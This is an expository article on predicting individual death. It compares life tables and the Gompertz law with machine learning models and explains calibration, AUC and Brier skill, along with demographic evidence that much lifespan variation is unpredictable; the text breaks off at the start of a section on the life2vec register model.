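# Machine Learning Predictions of Individual Death Compared with Life Tables

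## How life tables work and how a prediction of death is scored

A mortality prediction is an estimate of the chance that a person will die within a stated period, called the horizon. Insurers, pension funds and governments have long made such estimates with life tables. A life table gives, for each age and usually each sex, the probability of dying within a year and the share of people who survive to that age, so every 52-year-old woman in the country gets the same risk. Researchers now also train machine learning models to estimate an individual's risk from life histories, hospital records, electrocardiograms or photographs. Judging whether such a model adds anything requires knowing what the table already provides and scoring both on the same people.

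### From deaths to a life table

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the 2024 death rates to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns. The group faces 2024's infant mortality in its first year, 2024's mortality at age 52 when its members turn 52, and so on until none remain. Demographers call this a period table. A cohort table instead follows real people born in one year until the last of them dies, but the data for that are usually missing or incomplete. The period table is a snapshot of 2024 and does not forecast medical progress or the next epidemic.

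The calculation starts with two counts for each age $x$: the deaths during the year, $D_x$, and the people of that age alive at midyear, $P_x$. The yearly probability of dying is

$$q_x = \frac{D_x}{P_x + \tfrac{1}{2}D_x}$$

The denominator includes half the year's deaths because deaths fall, on average, midway through a year of age. By midyear about half of those who will die have already died, so adding them back gives the number at risk from the start. If 100,000 people of age 65 were alive at midyear and 1,280 died during the year, the probability of death would be 1,280 / 100,640, or 0.0127, which is the 2024 figure for that age.

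Everything else in the table follows from $q_x$. The number of survivors at the next birthday is $l_{x+1} = l_x(1 - q_x)$, starting from $l_0 = 100{,}000$, and the deaths in between are $d_x = l_x - l_{x+1}$. The group lives $L_x = l_x - \tfrac{1}{2}d_x$ person-years during that year of age, again on the assumption that deaths fall midway. Adding up $L_x$ from age $x$ to the end of the table gives $T_x$, all the years the group has left, and dividing by the number of survivors gives the remaining life expectancy, $e_x = T_x / l_x$. These rows for both sexes together come from the 2024 table:

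| Age $x$ | Probability of dying within a year, $q_x$ | Survivors, $l_x$ | Deaths before next birthday, $d_x$ | Person-years left, $T_x$ | Life expectancy, $e_x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.002190 | 96,428 | 211 | 3,953,584 | 41.0 |
| 52 | 0.004529 | 93,004 | 421 | 2,814,724 | 30.3 |
| 65 | 0.012723 | 84,133 | 1,070 | 1,654,181 | 19.7 |
| 80 | 0.046154 | 58,997 | 2,723 | 552,320 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 0.138036 | 25,811 | 3,563 | 119,305 | 4.6 |

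The survivor column also gives the risk of death over any longer period. Of the 93,004 people alive at age 52, 91,130 reach 56, so the four-year risk at 52 is 1 − 91,130/93,004, or 2.0%. The same calculation gives 20.1% at age 80.

Life expectancy, the most quoted column of a life table, is a poor guide to how long any one person will live. A 65-year-old has 19.7 years left on average, but by the same table one in six 65-year-olds dies before 75 and 31% live to 90.

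The formulas need adjusting at the youngest and oldest ages. Infant deaths cluster soon after birth, so the assumption that deaths occur midway through the year on average fails at age 0, and the statisticians use a separate formula. At old ages the data are unreliable. For ages 66 to 94, Arias and colleagues blend death certificates and census counts with records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, which requires proof of age. For ages 95 to 99 they use Medicare records alone. They then fit a smooth curve to the death rates from 85 to 99 and extend it to 120.

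Life tables can be split into smaller groups, but everyone of the same age in a group still gets the same risk. In 2024 the risk of dying within a year at age 52 was 0.57% for men and 0.34% for women. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which covers 2023 and a slightly different population, has 0.59% and 0.36%. Arias and colleagues also publish tables by race and Hispanic origin, in which life expectancy at birth ranges from 71.1 years for American Indians and Alaska Natives to 85.8 for Asian Americans.

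### The Gompertz law

The risk column in these tables has a regular shape. In 1825 the London actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed the Royal Society that over much of adult life the death rate rises exponentially with age. His practical aim, as Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, recounts, was to put the pricing of annuities on a sounder footing. The modern statement uses the hazard, the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive:

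$$\mu(x) = \alpha e^{\beta x}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the level of the hazard and $\beta$ sets how fast it rises with age. The logarithm of the hazard rises linearly with age, and the hazard doubles every $\ln 2 / \beta$ years. The chance of surviving from birth to age $x$ is $\exp\left(-\int_0^x \mu(s)\,ds\right)$, so the hazard determines the whole survivor column.

Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fitted the law to US men for 2010–2019 and got $\alpha \approx 5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ and $\beta \approx 0.085$ per year of age. The straight line fits closely from about age 40 onwards. These values give a yearly risk of about 5.3% at age 80, compared with 5.4% in the 2024 table for men. At a slope of 0.085, the risk doubles every eight years or slightly more, in agreement with the roughly 8 years Kirkwood cites for populations as different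 as India in 1900 and Sweden in 1949. Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, take a slope near 0.1 as typical of adults, which gives a doubling time of about seven years.

In the official table, the yearly risk of death for both sexes together is 0.45% at age 52, 0.88% at 60, 1.58% at 68, 3.04% at 76 and 7.10% at 84. The risk grows by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3 over each eight-year step.

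Infants die at much higher rates than the law implies, and so do people between about 10 and 40, whose excess deaths Flietner and colleagues attribute to things like risk-taking, suicide and war. The actuary William Makeham later added a constant, $\gamma$, for deaths unrelated to age. At the oldest ages, the death rate rises more slowly than the law implies. Gompertz noticed that in his tables the yearly death rate stayed almost constant, at about 0.25, from age 92. Patricio and Missov used records from twelve countries to estimate the age at which this slowdown occurs in people born between 1840 and 1910. It came later in each successive generation, and in the most recent ones the fitted curve starts to bend near age 100 and flattens only after 108. They attribute the slowdown to selection. Frail people die earlier, so the survivors are a hardier group, and the group's hazard can level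 off while each person's own hazard keeps rising. Above about 108, most of the countries have fewer than ten deaths for each age and birth year, so the late plateaus are projections.

For predictions about adults under 90, the exponential part matters most because it makes age a powerful predictor. It also allows other risk factors to be expressed as years of age. If someone's hazard is $k$ times the average at every age, their risk equals that of an average person $\ln k / \beta$ years older. With $\beta = 0.085$, doubled risk is equivalent to being about eight years older. Kirkwood gives an example of risk multiplied by a similar factor at every age. In 1945, Australian prisoners of war in Japanese camps died at far higher rates than civilians at home, yet on a logarithmic scale the two groups' death rates rose with age along parallel lines.

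### How insurers refine the table

An insurer that charged everyone of the same age and sex the same price would overcharge healthy people and attract sick ones. According to the Society of Actuaries (2014), US insurers began to price smokers and nonsmokers separately in about 1980 and added "preferred" classes for healthier applicants in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The 2015 industry table has all of these refinements. It is based on 2.6 million deaths among policyholders of 51 companies between 2002 and 2009, according to the Society of Actuaries' *2015 Valuation Basic Table Report* (2018). It has main tables for smokers and nonsmokers of each sex, and further divides nonsmokers into ten risk classes and smokers into four. The nonsmoker classes run from RR50 for the best risks to RR175 for the worst, where RR stands for relative risk and RR100 is the main table.

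Insurers' life tables also account for time since underwriting (the insurer's assessment of an applicant's risk before setting a price). Someone who passed a medical check last month is a lower risk than someone of the same age who passed one twenty years ago, whose health may have worsened since. Actuaries call the years in which this advantage lasts the select period. It was 15 years in the tables built on 1975–80 data, and Society of Actuaries (2015) gives 25 years for the 2015 table. After that, policyholders have an "ultimate" rate that doesn't depend on when the check took place.

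An insurer's table already uses some personal information, so it is much harder for a machine learning model to beat than a national table is. But it still gives the same rate to any two nonsmoking men of the same age and class whose policies have the same date.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated risks and outcomes. Write $p$ for the stated risk and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for a death within the horizon and 0 for survival. A prediction is calibrated if

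$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid p = r) = r \quad \text{for every stated risk } r,$$

which means that of all the people given 10%, about one in ten die. In practice researchers sort people into bands of similar stated risk and compare the average risk in each band with the share who died. Whether a figure that holds for a band means anything for one person in it is a harder matter, and a later section takes it up.

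Actuaries routinely use a coarser check, the ratio of actual to expected deaths. They add up the stated risks to get the expected number of deaths, then divide the actual number by it. A ratio of 100% means that the table was right on average. For example, the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2019 Individual Life Insurance Mortality Experience Report* (2024) applies this check to deaths in 2012–2019, using the 2015 table to calculate the expected number.

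A ratio near 100% can hide large errors within the group. When the 2015 team compared the 2002–2009 deaths with the previous industry table, from 2008, the overall ratio, weighted by the sums insured, was 94.5%. For the smallest policies it was 108%, and for one of the largest size bands 75%. For deaths within two years of buying a policy at ages 70 to 74, the ratio was 140% counted by policies but 71% weighted by the sums insured, because people with big policies died much less often than those with small ones.

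A life table that is accurate for a country can also be wrong for a group within it. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Mortality shows improvement in new group life study*, Matt Sawyer of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re put mortality among people with group life insurance about 30% to 40% below that of the US population. Most of them are well enough to hold a job. A population table would predict about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many deaths as actually occur in this group.

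Discrimination is a separate property: how well a prediction ranks those who die above those who survive. The usual measure is the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who died had a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen survivor. With $n_1$ deaths and $n_0$ survivors,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{died}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{survived}}\left[\mathbf{1}(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(p_i = p_j)\right]$$

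The score is calculated from every pair of one person who died and one who survived. A pair counts as 1 if the person who died had the higher predicted risk, a half if the two risks were equal, and 0 if the survivor's was higher. The score is the average over all pairs, so random guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If 10,000 Americans who are all 52 are each given the table's four-year risk of 2.0%, and they are typical of the country, about 200 of them die and the calibration is excellent. The AUC is exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. *The contributions of stochastic demography and social inequality to lifespan variability* (Caswell, 2023) compares a life table to a Galton box, a board on which identical balls bounce off rows of pins and land in different slots. In the table, a woman who dies at 50 and one who dies at 95 faced the same risk at every age they both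 reached. Real women differ, as Caswell notes, but the table does not distinguish between them. The four-year risk at 52 is 2.5% for men and 1.5% for women, and using these separate risks in a group that is half men and half women raises the AUC only to about 0.56.

A model can also rank people well by risk but give the wrong risks. The AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so tripling every risk from a good model would leave its AUC unchanged but make the figures useless for pricing a policy or informing a patient. A study that reports only an AUC therefore doesn't show whether its model is well calibrated.

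### The Brier score and skill

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but the raw value means little when deaths are rare. Among the 10,000 people aged 52, predicting a 2% risk for everyone gives a score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Predicting zero risk for everyone, which is plainly wrong, gives 0.0200, which is only slightly worse. Both are far below the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone.

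Researchers therefore report skill, the share of a baseline's error that a model removes:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A model's skill is 0 if it predicts no better than the baseline, 1 if its predictions are perfect, and negative if it does worse than the baseline. Skill depends on the choice of baseline as much as on the model, so a model can show solid skill against a baseline that gives everyone the same risk and none against a life table that gives risk by age and sex.

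For calibrated predictions there is a useful shortcut. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of the group that dies within the horizon. The skill against a constant risk of $\pi$ then equals

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

so a calibrated model earns skill only by spreading people out, giving some a risk well above the base rate and others a risk well below it. A life table applied to people of one age does not spread them at all.

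### Why the age range of the test group matters

Spread is also why the same life table can look strong in one study and feeble in another. Suppose that a test group has the age mix of the life table's own imaginary population, that the horizon is four years, and that age is the only thing used to predict. A range such as 20 to 90 runs from the 20th birthday to the 90th. The 2024 US table then gives these results:

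| Ages in the test group | Share who die within four years | AUC of age alone | Skill against one risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 90 | 5.5% | about 0.85 | about 15% |
| 35 to 65 | 2.2% | about 0.67 | about 1% |
| 52 only | 2.0% | 0.50 | 0% |

Every row uses the same table of risks. In the widest group, half of the people are under 50, and they account for only 7% of the deaths. In most pairs of one person who died and one who survived, the person who died is therefore older, so age ranks the pair correctly without any information about health. Between 35 and 65, the risks are much closer together, so age ranks a smaller share of pairs correctly.

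This makes AUCs from different studies hard to compare. For example, one model might have an AUC of 0.86 on people aged 20 to 90, and another 0.78 on people aged 35 to 65. If ranking by age alone would score 0.85 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, the first model adds only 0.01 and the second adds 0.11. A model's gain over age and sex in the same people is the more useful measure, but readers can't calculate it unless the study also reports the life table's AUC.

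There is still a reasonable case for testing on wide age ranges, because hospitals and insurers deal with people of all ages and a model for general use has to work across them. But a high AUC on a wide age range is not evidence that the model has found anything besides age, so the life table's result should be reported beside it.

### What a flag means: a worked example

People often use predictions to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to call a patient in or ask an applicant for another test. They choose a cut-off, and the model flags everyone whose predicted risk is above it. Sensitivity is the share of people who die that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of survivors that it did not flag.

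Among the same 10,000 people with a four-year risk of death of 2%, 200 die and 9,800 survive. A model that flags 70% of those who die and clears 90% of those who survive would correctly flag 140 people and wrongly flag 980. Of the 1,120 people flagged, 140 die.

So a flagged person has a 12.5% chance of dying within four years. The 70% is the share of deaths that the model flagged, not a flagged person's chance of dying. False alarms outnumber correct flags seven to one because only 2% of the group died, which leaves 49 survivors for every death. For half of the flagged people to die, with sensitivity still at 70%, the model would have to leave about 98.6% of survivors unflagged.

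The model is still far better than the life table here. If a doctor picked 1,120 of these people at random, which is all a table allows for people of the same age, the list would include about 22 of the deaths. Picking only men would raise that to about 28. The model's list includes 140. Among the 8,880 people the model does not flag, 60 die, a risk of 0.7%, or about a third of the average. That is reassuring for most of them, but this group still accounts for 30% of all the deaths.

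The model's accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly, is 89.6%. Predicting that nobody will die would score 98%, so accuracy is a bad measure for rare events. Because the model has only two levels of risk, flagged and unflagged, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, 0.80. If it gives flagged people a risk of 12.5% and unflagged people a risk of 0.7%, it is calibrated, its Brier score is 0.0182, and its skill is about 7% compared with predicting a 2% risk for everyone. The AUC shows that the model ranks people well by risk, but the low skill shows that most of the uncertainty about who will die remains. The section on register models explains another score, created for life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers.

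The meaning of a flag also changes with the base rate. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $\pi$, the share of flagged people who die is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The same two rates, 70% and 90%, applied to 10,000 people of other ages with the four-year risks from the 2024 US table, give very different lists:

| Age | Four-year risk | Deaths | People flagged | Deaths among the flagged | Share of the flagged who die |
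|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.7% | 72 | 1,043 | 50 | 5% |
| 52 | 2.0% | 200 | 1,120 | 140 | 12.5% |
| 80 | 20.1% | 2,013 | 2,208 | 1,409 | 64% |

One in twenty flags is correct at age 35, compared with nearly two in three at age 80. A real model's sensitivity and specificity would also change between those ages, so anyone using the model at a new age, or in a group with a different base rate, has to measure them again.

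## Demographic theory and surveys on how far lifespans can be predicted

The model in that example flagged 70% of the coming deaths but left most of the uncertainty about who would die unresolved. Demographers can estimate from death rates alone how much of this uncertainty a description of a person could ever remove, and their estimates are low. Tests on census records and surveys have also given low figures, although the results depend heavily on how old the information is and whether the test mixes people of different ages.

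### People with identical risks die at different ages

If everyone had a death rate of 1 in 80 per year at every age, the average life would last 80 years, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, would also be 80 years. Some people would die as babies and about one in twelve would live past 200, even though everyone faced the same risk. Caswell notes that the decay of radioactive atoms follows the same pattern. In human populations, the death rate rises steeply with age, which narrows the spread of ages at death, but the spread remains wide even in calculations that give everyone the same risks. Caswell calls this variation in outcomes among people with identical risks "individual stochasticity".

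Real people also differ in their chances, and the variance of lifespans (the square of the standard deviation) splits neatly into the two parts. Divide a population into groups, and let $w_i$ be the share of people in group $i$, $m_i$ their average lifespan, $v_i$ the variance of their lifespans and $m$ the overall average. Then

$$\text{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i v_i}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (m_i - m)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

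The between-group share of the total variance in lifespans is the most that a model can explain if it uses only each person's group. The share of variance that a model explains is written as $R^2$. Like skill for yes-or-no predictions, it is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction.

Caswell divided German men aged 40 into four equal groups by household income and compared the variance in remaining lifespan within and between the groups. The poorest quarter could expect to live another 31.6 years and the richest 37.3, a gap of almost six years. But the variance within the groups was about 142 (a standard deviation of 12 years) and the variance between them was 4.4, so income explained about 3% of the variance in how long these men lived.

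Other groupings gave similar results. Among Germans, education explained 5% of the variance for men and 1% for women, while type of work explained 2% for men and 5% for women. In the United States, the richest 1% of women at age 40 can expect to live 10.1 years longer than the poorest 1%, yet Caswell found that grouping women by income percentile explained 3.6% of the variance in their remaining years. In Scotland, neighbourhood deprivation explained at most 4% at any age in the four census years studied.

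People might differ much more in ways that nobody has measured than in things a census can record, such as income and education. Demographers model these unmeasured differences by giving each person a "frailty", a fixed number that multiplies their hazard of death at every age, and estimating how widely frailty would have to vary to fit the observed deaths. In *Inherited frailty and longevity* (1988), the demographer James Vaupel assumed, as an extreme case, that children inherit their parents' frailty completely. Even then, frailty explained only 2 to 5% of the variance in lifespan, so the lifespans of parents and children would barely correlate. Caswell puts the share at 5 to 10%, drawing on later work with French, Italian and Swedish records.

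### Why doubling someone's risk explains so little

Vaupel's figure is surprising, because it is natural to expect that people with very different risks would die at very different ages. The Gompertz law from the previous section shows what goes wrong with that expectation. Suppose that a person's hazard at age $x$ is $k\alpha e^{\beta x}$, where $k$ is a personal multiplier. Leaving aside the small risk in the first years of life, the age at death is

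$$X \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} - \ln k + \ln E\right]$$

where $E$ is a random draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The middle term holds everything about the person. The last term is pure chance, and its size is the same for everyone.

With a slope $\beta$ of 0.1, doubling the hazard lowers the age at death by $\ln 2 / 0.1$, or 6.9 years. The standard deviation of $\ln E$ is about 1.28, so lifespans among people with identical risks have a standard deviation of 12.8 years. If half the population has normal risk and half has doubled risk, each group's average lies 3.5 years from the overall average. The variance between the groups is then about 12 and the variance within them about 164, so the grouping explains 12/176, or 7%, of the variance in lifespan. A guess based on the overall average will typically be wrong by 13.3 years, and a guess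 based on the group's average by 12.8.

The choice of 0.1 affects the years but not the 7%. Estimated slopes for humans usually fall between 0.07 and 0.12, the range given in *Modeling biological age and its link with the aging process*, and a different slope stretches or shrinks both the gap and the spread by the same factor. The share explained is

$$\frac{(\ln k)^2}{(\ln k)^2 + 2\pi^2/3}$$

with $\pi$ here the ordinary 3.14. The table applies this to two groups of equal size, which is the most favourable split for any given $k$. The last column takes one person from each group, both alive at the same age, and gives the chance that the person at higher risk dies first, which is $k/(k+1)$.

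| Ratio of the two groups' hazards | Gap in average age at death (slope 0.1) | Share of variance explained | Chance that the higher-risk person dies first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 2% | 60% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 7% | 67% |
| 3.5 | 12.5 years | 19% | 78% |
| 5 | 16.1 years | 28% | 83% |
| 13 | 25.6 years | 50% | 93% |

Splitting the population into two equal groups would explain half of the variance in lifespan only if one group had 13 times the hazard of the other at every age. The ratio of 3.5 is between the worst and best nonsmoker classes in the 2015 US insurance table, and few applicants fall into either class. The calculation also assumes that a multiplier lasts from birth to death, whereas insurers find that the advantage of a recent medical check wears off.

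In the last two columns, a doubled hazard correctly predicts who will die first in two pairs out of three, which is respectable, but it explains only 7% of the variance. Ranking people by risk is much easier than predicting when any of them will die, so studies that report different measures can seem to disagree when they don't.

### A test on men born in 1910

Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, measured how well models predict lifespans in practice, rather than how well they could in theory with given differences in risk. They used records of 121,000 American men born in 1910 from CenSoc, a public dataset that links people's 1940 census entries to their Social Security death records. The census recorded each man's education, income, occupation, race, marital status and whether he owned or rented his home, at age 29 or 30. The death records covered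 1975 to 2005, so every man in the study died between the ages of 64 and 95.

Breen and Seltzer trained seven algorithms, and an ensemble that weighted them by performance, on data from three-quarters of the men, then compared predicted and actual ages at death for the remaining quarter. The ensemble did best, explaining 1.3% of the variation in lifespan ($R^2$ = 0.013), with a correlation of 0.114 between predicted and actual age at death. Its error was less than 1% smaller than the error from predicting the average age at death for every man.

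Most of the predictions fell between ages 76 and 82. This narrow range is appropriate when the available information is weak. With a correlation of 0.114, errors are smallest when predictions vary only about a ninth as much as the lifespans themselves, so a wider spread would have produced larger errors.

The score was low even though lifespans differed between social groups. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling, and years of education and occupational prestige were the two most useful predictors. But *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, a plain-language summary (Breen and Seltzer), reports that ages at death within any educational group spread over more than 25 years. Scores were also low in other tests. Separate runs for each birth year from 1900 to 1920 gave between 0.5% and 1.4%, and a dataset that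 included women, with deaths from 1988 to 2005, gave 1.2%.

Three features of the study lower its figure. First, it left out everyone who died before 64 or after 95; about 65% of the cohort died between those ages. In Caswell's American figures, the share of variance that income explains is largest at age 40 and falls steadily with age, so a study confined to late deaths should find less. Second, the predictors were recorded more than thirty years before the first death in the study. Third, they include nothing about health or habits, because Breen and Seltzer wanted to know how far social position determines lifespan. They call the remaining error "irreducible", meaning variation among people with the same recorded characteristics. It is irreducible for a model with these census entries, but two men with identical entries may have had quite different blood pressure.

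### A test with health, habits and finances

The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey that repeatedly interviews people over 50, collects much of the information the census lacks. In *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) used it to train 12 models on more than 150 predictors, including behaviour, health history, biological measurements and finances. The models included Cox models, random forests and deep neural networks, according to Myrskylä (2025) in *Koneoppiminen kuolevuustutkimuksessa*, a Finnish lecture on machine learning in mortality research. Cox models, the standard statistical method, estimate how much each factor multiplies the hazard, while random forests average many decision trees.

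The results were scored by mean AUC and by integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the whole follow-up period instead of taking it at one horizon. The baseline was a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates from the data the share of people still alive at each point and gives everyone that same curve. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026) notes that the baseline's AUC is 0.5 by construction, for the same reason that a life table scores 0.5 among people of one age. The models therefore need a lower Brier score than the baseline to show an improvement.

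In the version that Badolato and colleagues presented under the same title at a conference in 2024, the best mean AUC was 0.87, from models that used updated information from successive interviews. Statistical and machine learning models were about equally accurate, and none accounted for most of the variation in individual lifespans.

An AUC of 0.87 is compatible with failing to explain most of the variation, as the table of hazard ratios showed. It should also be compared with the AUC from age alone rather than with 0.5. Breen and Seltzer, describing the same study, say that age was by far the strongest predictor in all the models. As a rough guide, in a group with the age mix of the 2024 US life table between 55 and 95, ranking people by age alone produces an AUC of about 0.80 for death within ten years. The survey's age mix and follow-up are different, so subtracting 0.80 from 0.87 would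 not give the exact contribution of the other predictors. Still, a life table would probably achieve much of the improvement from 0.5 to 0.87, and the other predictors add a real but considerably smaller amount.

The survey also asks people to estimate their own chances of survival, which provides another baseline. *Subjective, Objective, and Observed Long-term Survival*, which used the same survey, found that prognostic calculators were more accurate than participants' own estimates, even though people know things about themselves that no questionnaire covers. Participants were more likely to underestimate their survival than to overestimate it. Badolato and colleagues found that people's estimates were least accurate in the same groups as the models' predictions (see the section on fairness).

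### One birth cohort or a fixed window

Breen and Seltzer's 1.3% and Badolato's 0.87 come from different scores and different study designs, and the design matters more than the choice of algorithm. In a fixed-window design, researchers pool people of many ages and predict who will die within, say, five years. In a cohort design, they take people born in one year and predict the age at which each will die.

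*Demographic Perspectives on Predicting Individual-level Mortality* (Breen and Seltzer, 2023), an early version of the 1910 study, contains both designs. Breen and Seltzer got an $R^2$ of 0.014 when they used early-adult characteristics to predict age at death within one cohort. When they predicted whether people aged 54 to 95 would die within ten years, they got 0.166, about twelve times as high.

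Caswell used the death rates of Swedish women to calculate how much of the variation in remaining years of life comes from age alone in a population of all ages. Age explained 85% of the variation in 2007 and 43% in 1891, when many more people died young. A plain life table accounts for this effect of age, but it explains none of the variation among women of the same age. In the same kind of calculation, income, education and neighbourhood never explained more than 5%.

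Even when age is left out of the predictors, a model can roughly estimate it from other survey answers, because older people are more likely to own their homes and to rate their health as poor. Studying people born in the same year prevents this, so Breen and Seltzer regard the cohort design as the cleaner test of what social circumstances explain.

The test on 1940 census data is also harsher for a second reason, unrelated to age. A man of 30 in that census was at least 34 years from death, whereas a participant in a fixed-window study may be six months from death and already ill. One fixed-window study that Breen and Seltzer review predicted deaths within five years among about 2,100 older people in Sonoma, California, from their physical activity, smoking, self-rated health and age. Its $R^2$ was 0.201, some of which surely reflects current health as well as age.

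The effect of current health, apart from age, is easiest to see over a short period among people of nearly the same age. *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* comes close to these conditions. It used 82 predictors from the electronic health records of 9,718 people in Hong Kong who had reached 100. The best model had an AUC of 0.707 for death within one year and 0.704 for death within two years. Age could contribute almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain over 0.5 came from medical information such as blood albumin levels and the number of recent hospital stays. However, all the models were poorly calibrated for death within five years.

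### Other life outcomes are hard to predict too

Other life events have also been hard to predict. The best-known attempt was the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15. They could use thousands of answers the families had given between the child's birth and age 9. Matthew Salganik of Princeton University and colleagues published the results in 2020. The best $R^2$ was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job. The winning entries were only slightly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

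Six outcomes are few, and the organisers might have chosen ones that were hard to predict. Salganik and a new group of colleagues have since returned to the same survey and tried to predict nearly everything in it. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from school suspensions to household income, from more than 15,000 variables, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With that many models, some will score best by luck, so they chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another.

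The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average for everybody. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a regression that used a single, automatically chosen variable. They define skill as the difference between the two $R^2$ values, which differs slightly from the definition used so far. The median difference was 0.01.

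A few outcomes were quite predictable, with scores of 0.62 for the youth's height, 0.63 for the caregiver's marriage to the other biological parent and 0.53 for household income. The single-variable regression also scored 0.53 for income, but only 0.33 for height, because the one variable it used was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, this two-variable model matched the best of the thousands of models, since a stable trait is easy to predict from an earlier measurement.

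Lifespan has no earlier measurement that could help predict it. It is also a single event, which is harder to predict than an average. In this study, composite scales, which combine several answers, had a median $R^2$ of 0.06, against 0.02 for the other outcomes. This may be why lifespan is near the bottom of the range while some social outcomes are not. Breen and Seltzer mention a study that used 4,000 variables to predict social and economic status in midlife and reached an $R^2$ of 0.5.

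The evidence from families bears on death only indirectly, because none of the outcomes was the length of a life. Each model also had data from at most 2,121 families. But the children were all born within about two years of one another, so differences in age had little effect on the scores, which is the main advantage of a cohort design. The survey also covered the broad range of information that people usually ask for when a prediction fails.

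### Whether richer or newer data would do better

The usual objection to these results is that the researchers had the wrong data. Breen and Seltzer partly agree, since a man's income and marriage at 30 are a poor guide to his circumstances at 60, and later events such as a divorce could be more predictive. But they argue that doubling or tripling the share of variation in lifespan explained would still leave it low, and three times 1.3% is about 4%. They make no such estimate for biological and behavioural data because they did not test any.

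Social differences might also be larger in a more recent generation than among men born in 1910. The Scottish figures give some support to this, because the share of variance that neighbourhood deprivation explains doubled between 1981 and 2011, although it remained below 4%.

A more general objection is that "chance" in these calculations is only a name for causes that nobody has measured yet. Caswell thinks scientists apply a double standard. In a drug trial, they attribute a difference between patients to the drug only after showing that it is too large to be luck, but with lifespans they tend to assume an undiscovered cause until someone proves that luck is enough. Breen and Seltzer note that even genetically identical twins who grew up in similar conditions die at very different ages. But hidden differences can matter a great deal in some species. Caswell describes 32 laboratory populations,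 mostly of insects, in which they typically explained about 35% of the variance in lifespan, and in a cohort of more than a million fruit flies they explained 41.5%. The mathematics therefore does not require the share explained by unmeasured differences to be small, and better evidence could raise the human estimates.

How far lifespans can be predicted depends on when the differences between people appear, and data on ages at death cannot settle that. The frailty model assumes that each person has a fixed frailty from birth. In 1994 Anatoli Yashin, Vaupel and Ivan Iachine showed that a different model, in which everyone starts equal and frailty then changes at random over a lifetime, produces exactly the same distribution of ages at death. If the second model is nearer the truth, even a perfect examination at birth would not help predict a person's lifespan, but one at 75 might help a lot.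 A tumour that appears at 72 counts as chance in a forecast made at 30, but is very important information for one made at 73.

This is the best argument that richer data would help, and it supports using recent data about a person's health more than a longer list of social characteristics. The results fit this argument, since the highest AUC in Badolato's study came with updated information, and the Hong Kong records distinguished between centenarians of almost the same age. It also means that the 2 to 5% from Vaupel and the 1.3% from Breen and Seltzer limit predictions made in early adulthood about deaths decades away, but not a model's predictions about the next year.

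Better methods might also improve predictions. *Transforming Mortality Prediction* (2025) applies a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to the Health and Retirement Study. The rationale is that older models often look at one risk factor at a time and assume a straight-line effect, while a transformer can pick up long-term connections among many factors. Badolato's comparison gives some reason to doubt that these limitations were what held predictions back, since random forests and neural networks can also represent such connections and did no better than the statistical models.

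Cantrell and colleagues expect somewhat more from larger datasets. Government registers cover far more people than any survey, which gives flexible models more to learn from, although each additional person helps less than the last. But registers contain the information administrators need, which may not be what predicts the outcome. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. The equivalent question for death is how long people expect to live, and their answers have been less accurate than a calculator's estimates. Registers that record diagnoses and hospital visits as they happen are probably more useful for predicting death, and life2vec is among the models trained on such records.

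## Models trained on national registers and biobanks

Denmark's registers link each resident's jobs, income and hospital visits through a personal identification number, so researchers can follow millions of people day by day without interviewing anyone. A team based mainly at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) built life2vec, which applies language-modelling methods to these records to predict who will die within four years. Delphi-2M later extended the idea to the health records of British volunteers, and LifeSentence extended it to a German household survey. All three beat the baselines their developers chose, so the significance of these results depends heavily on what those baselines were.

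### How life2vec turns a life into a sequence

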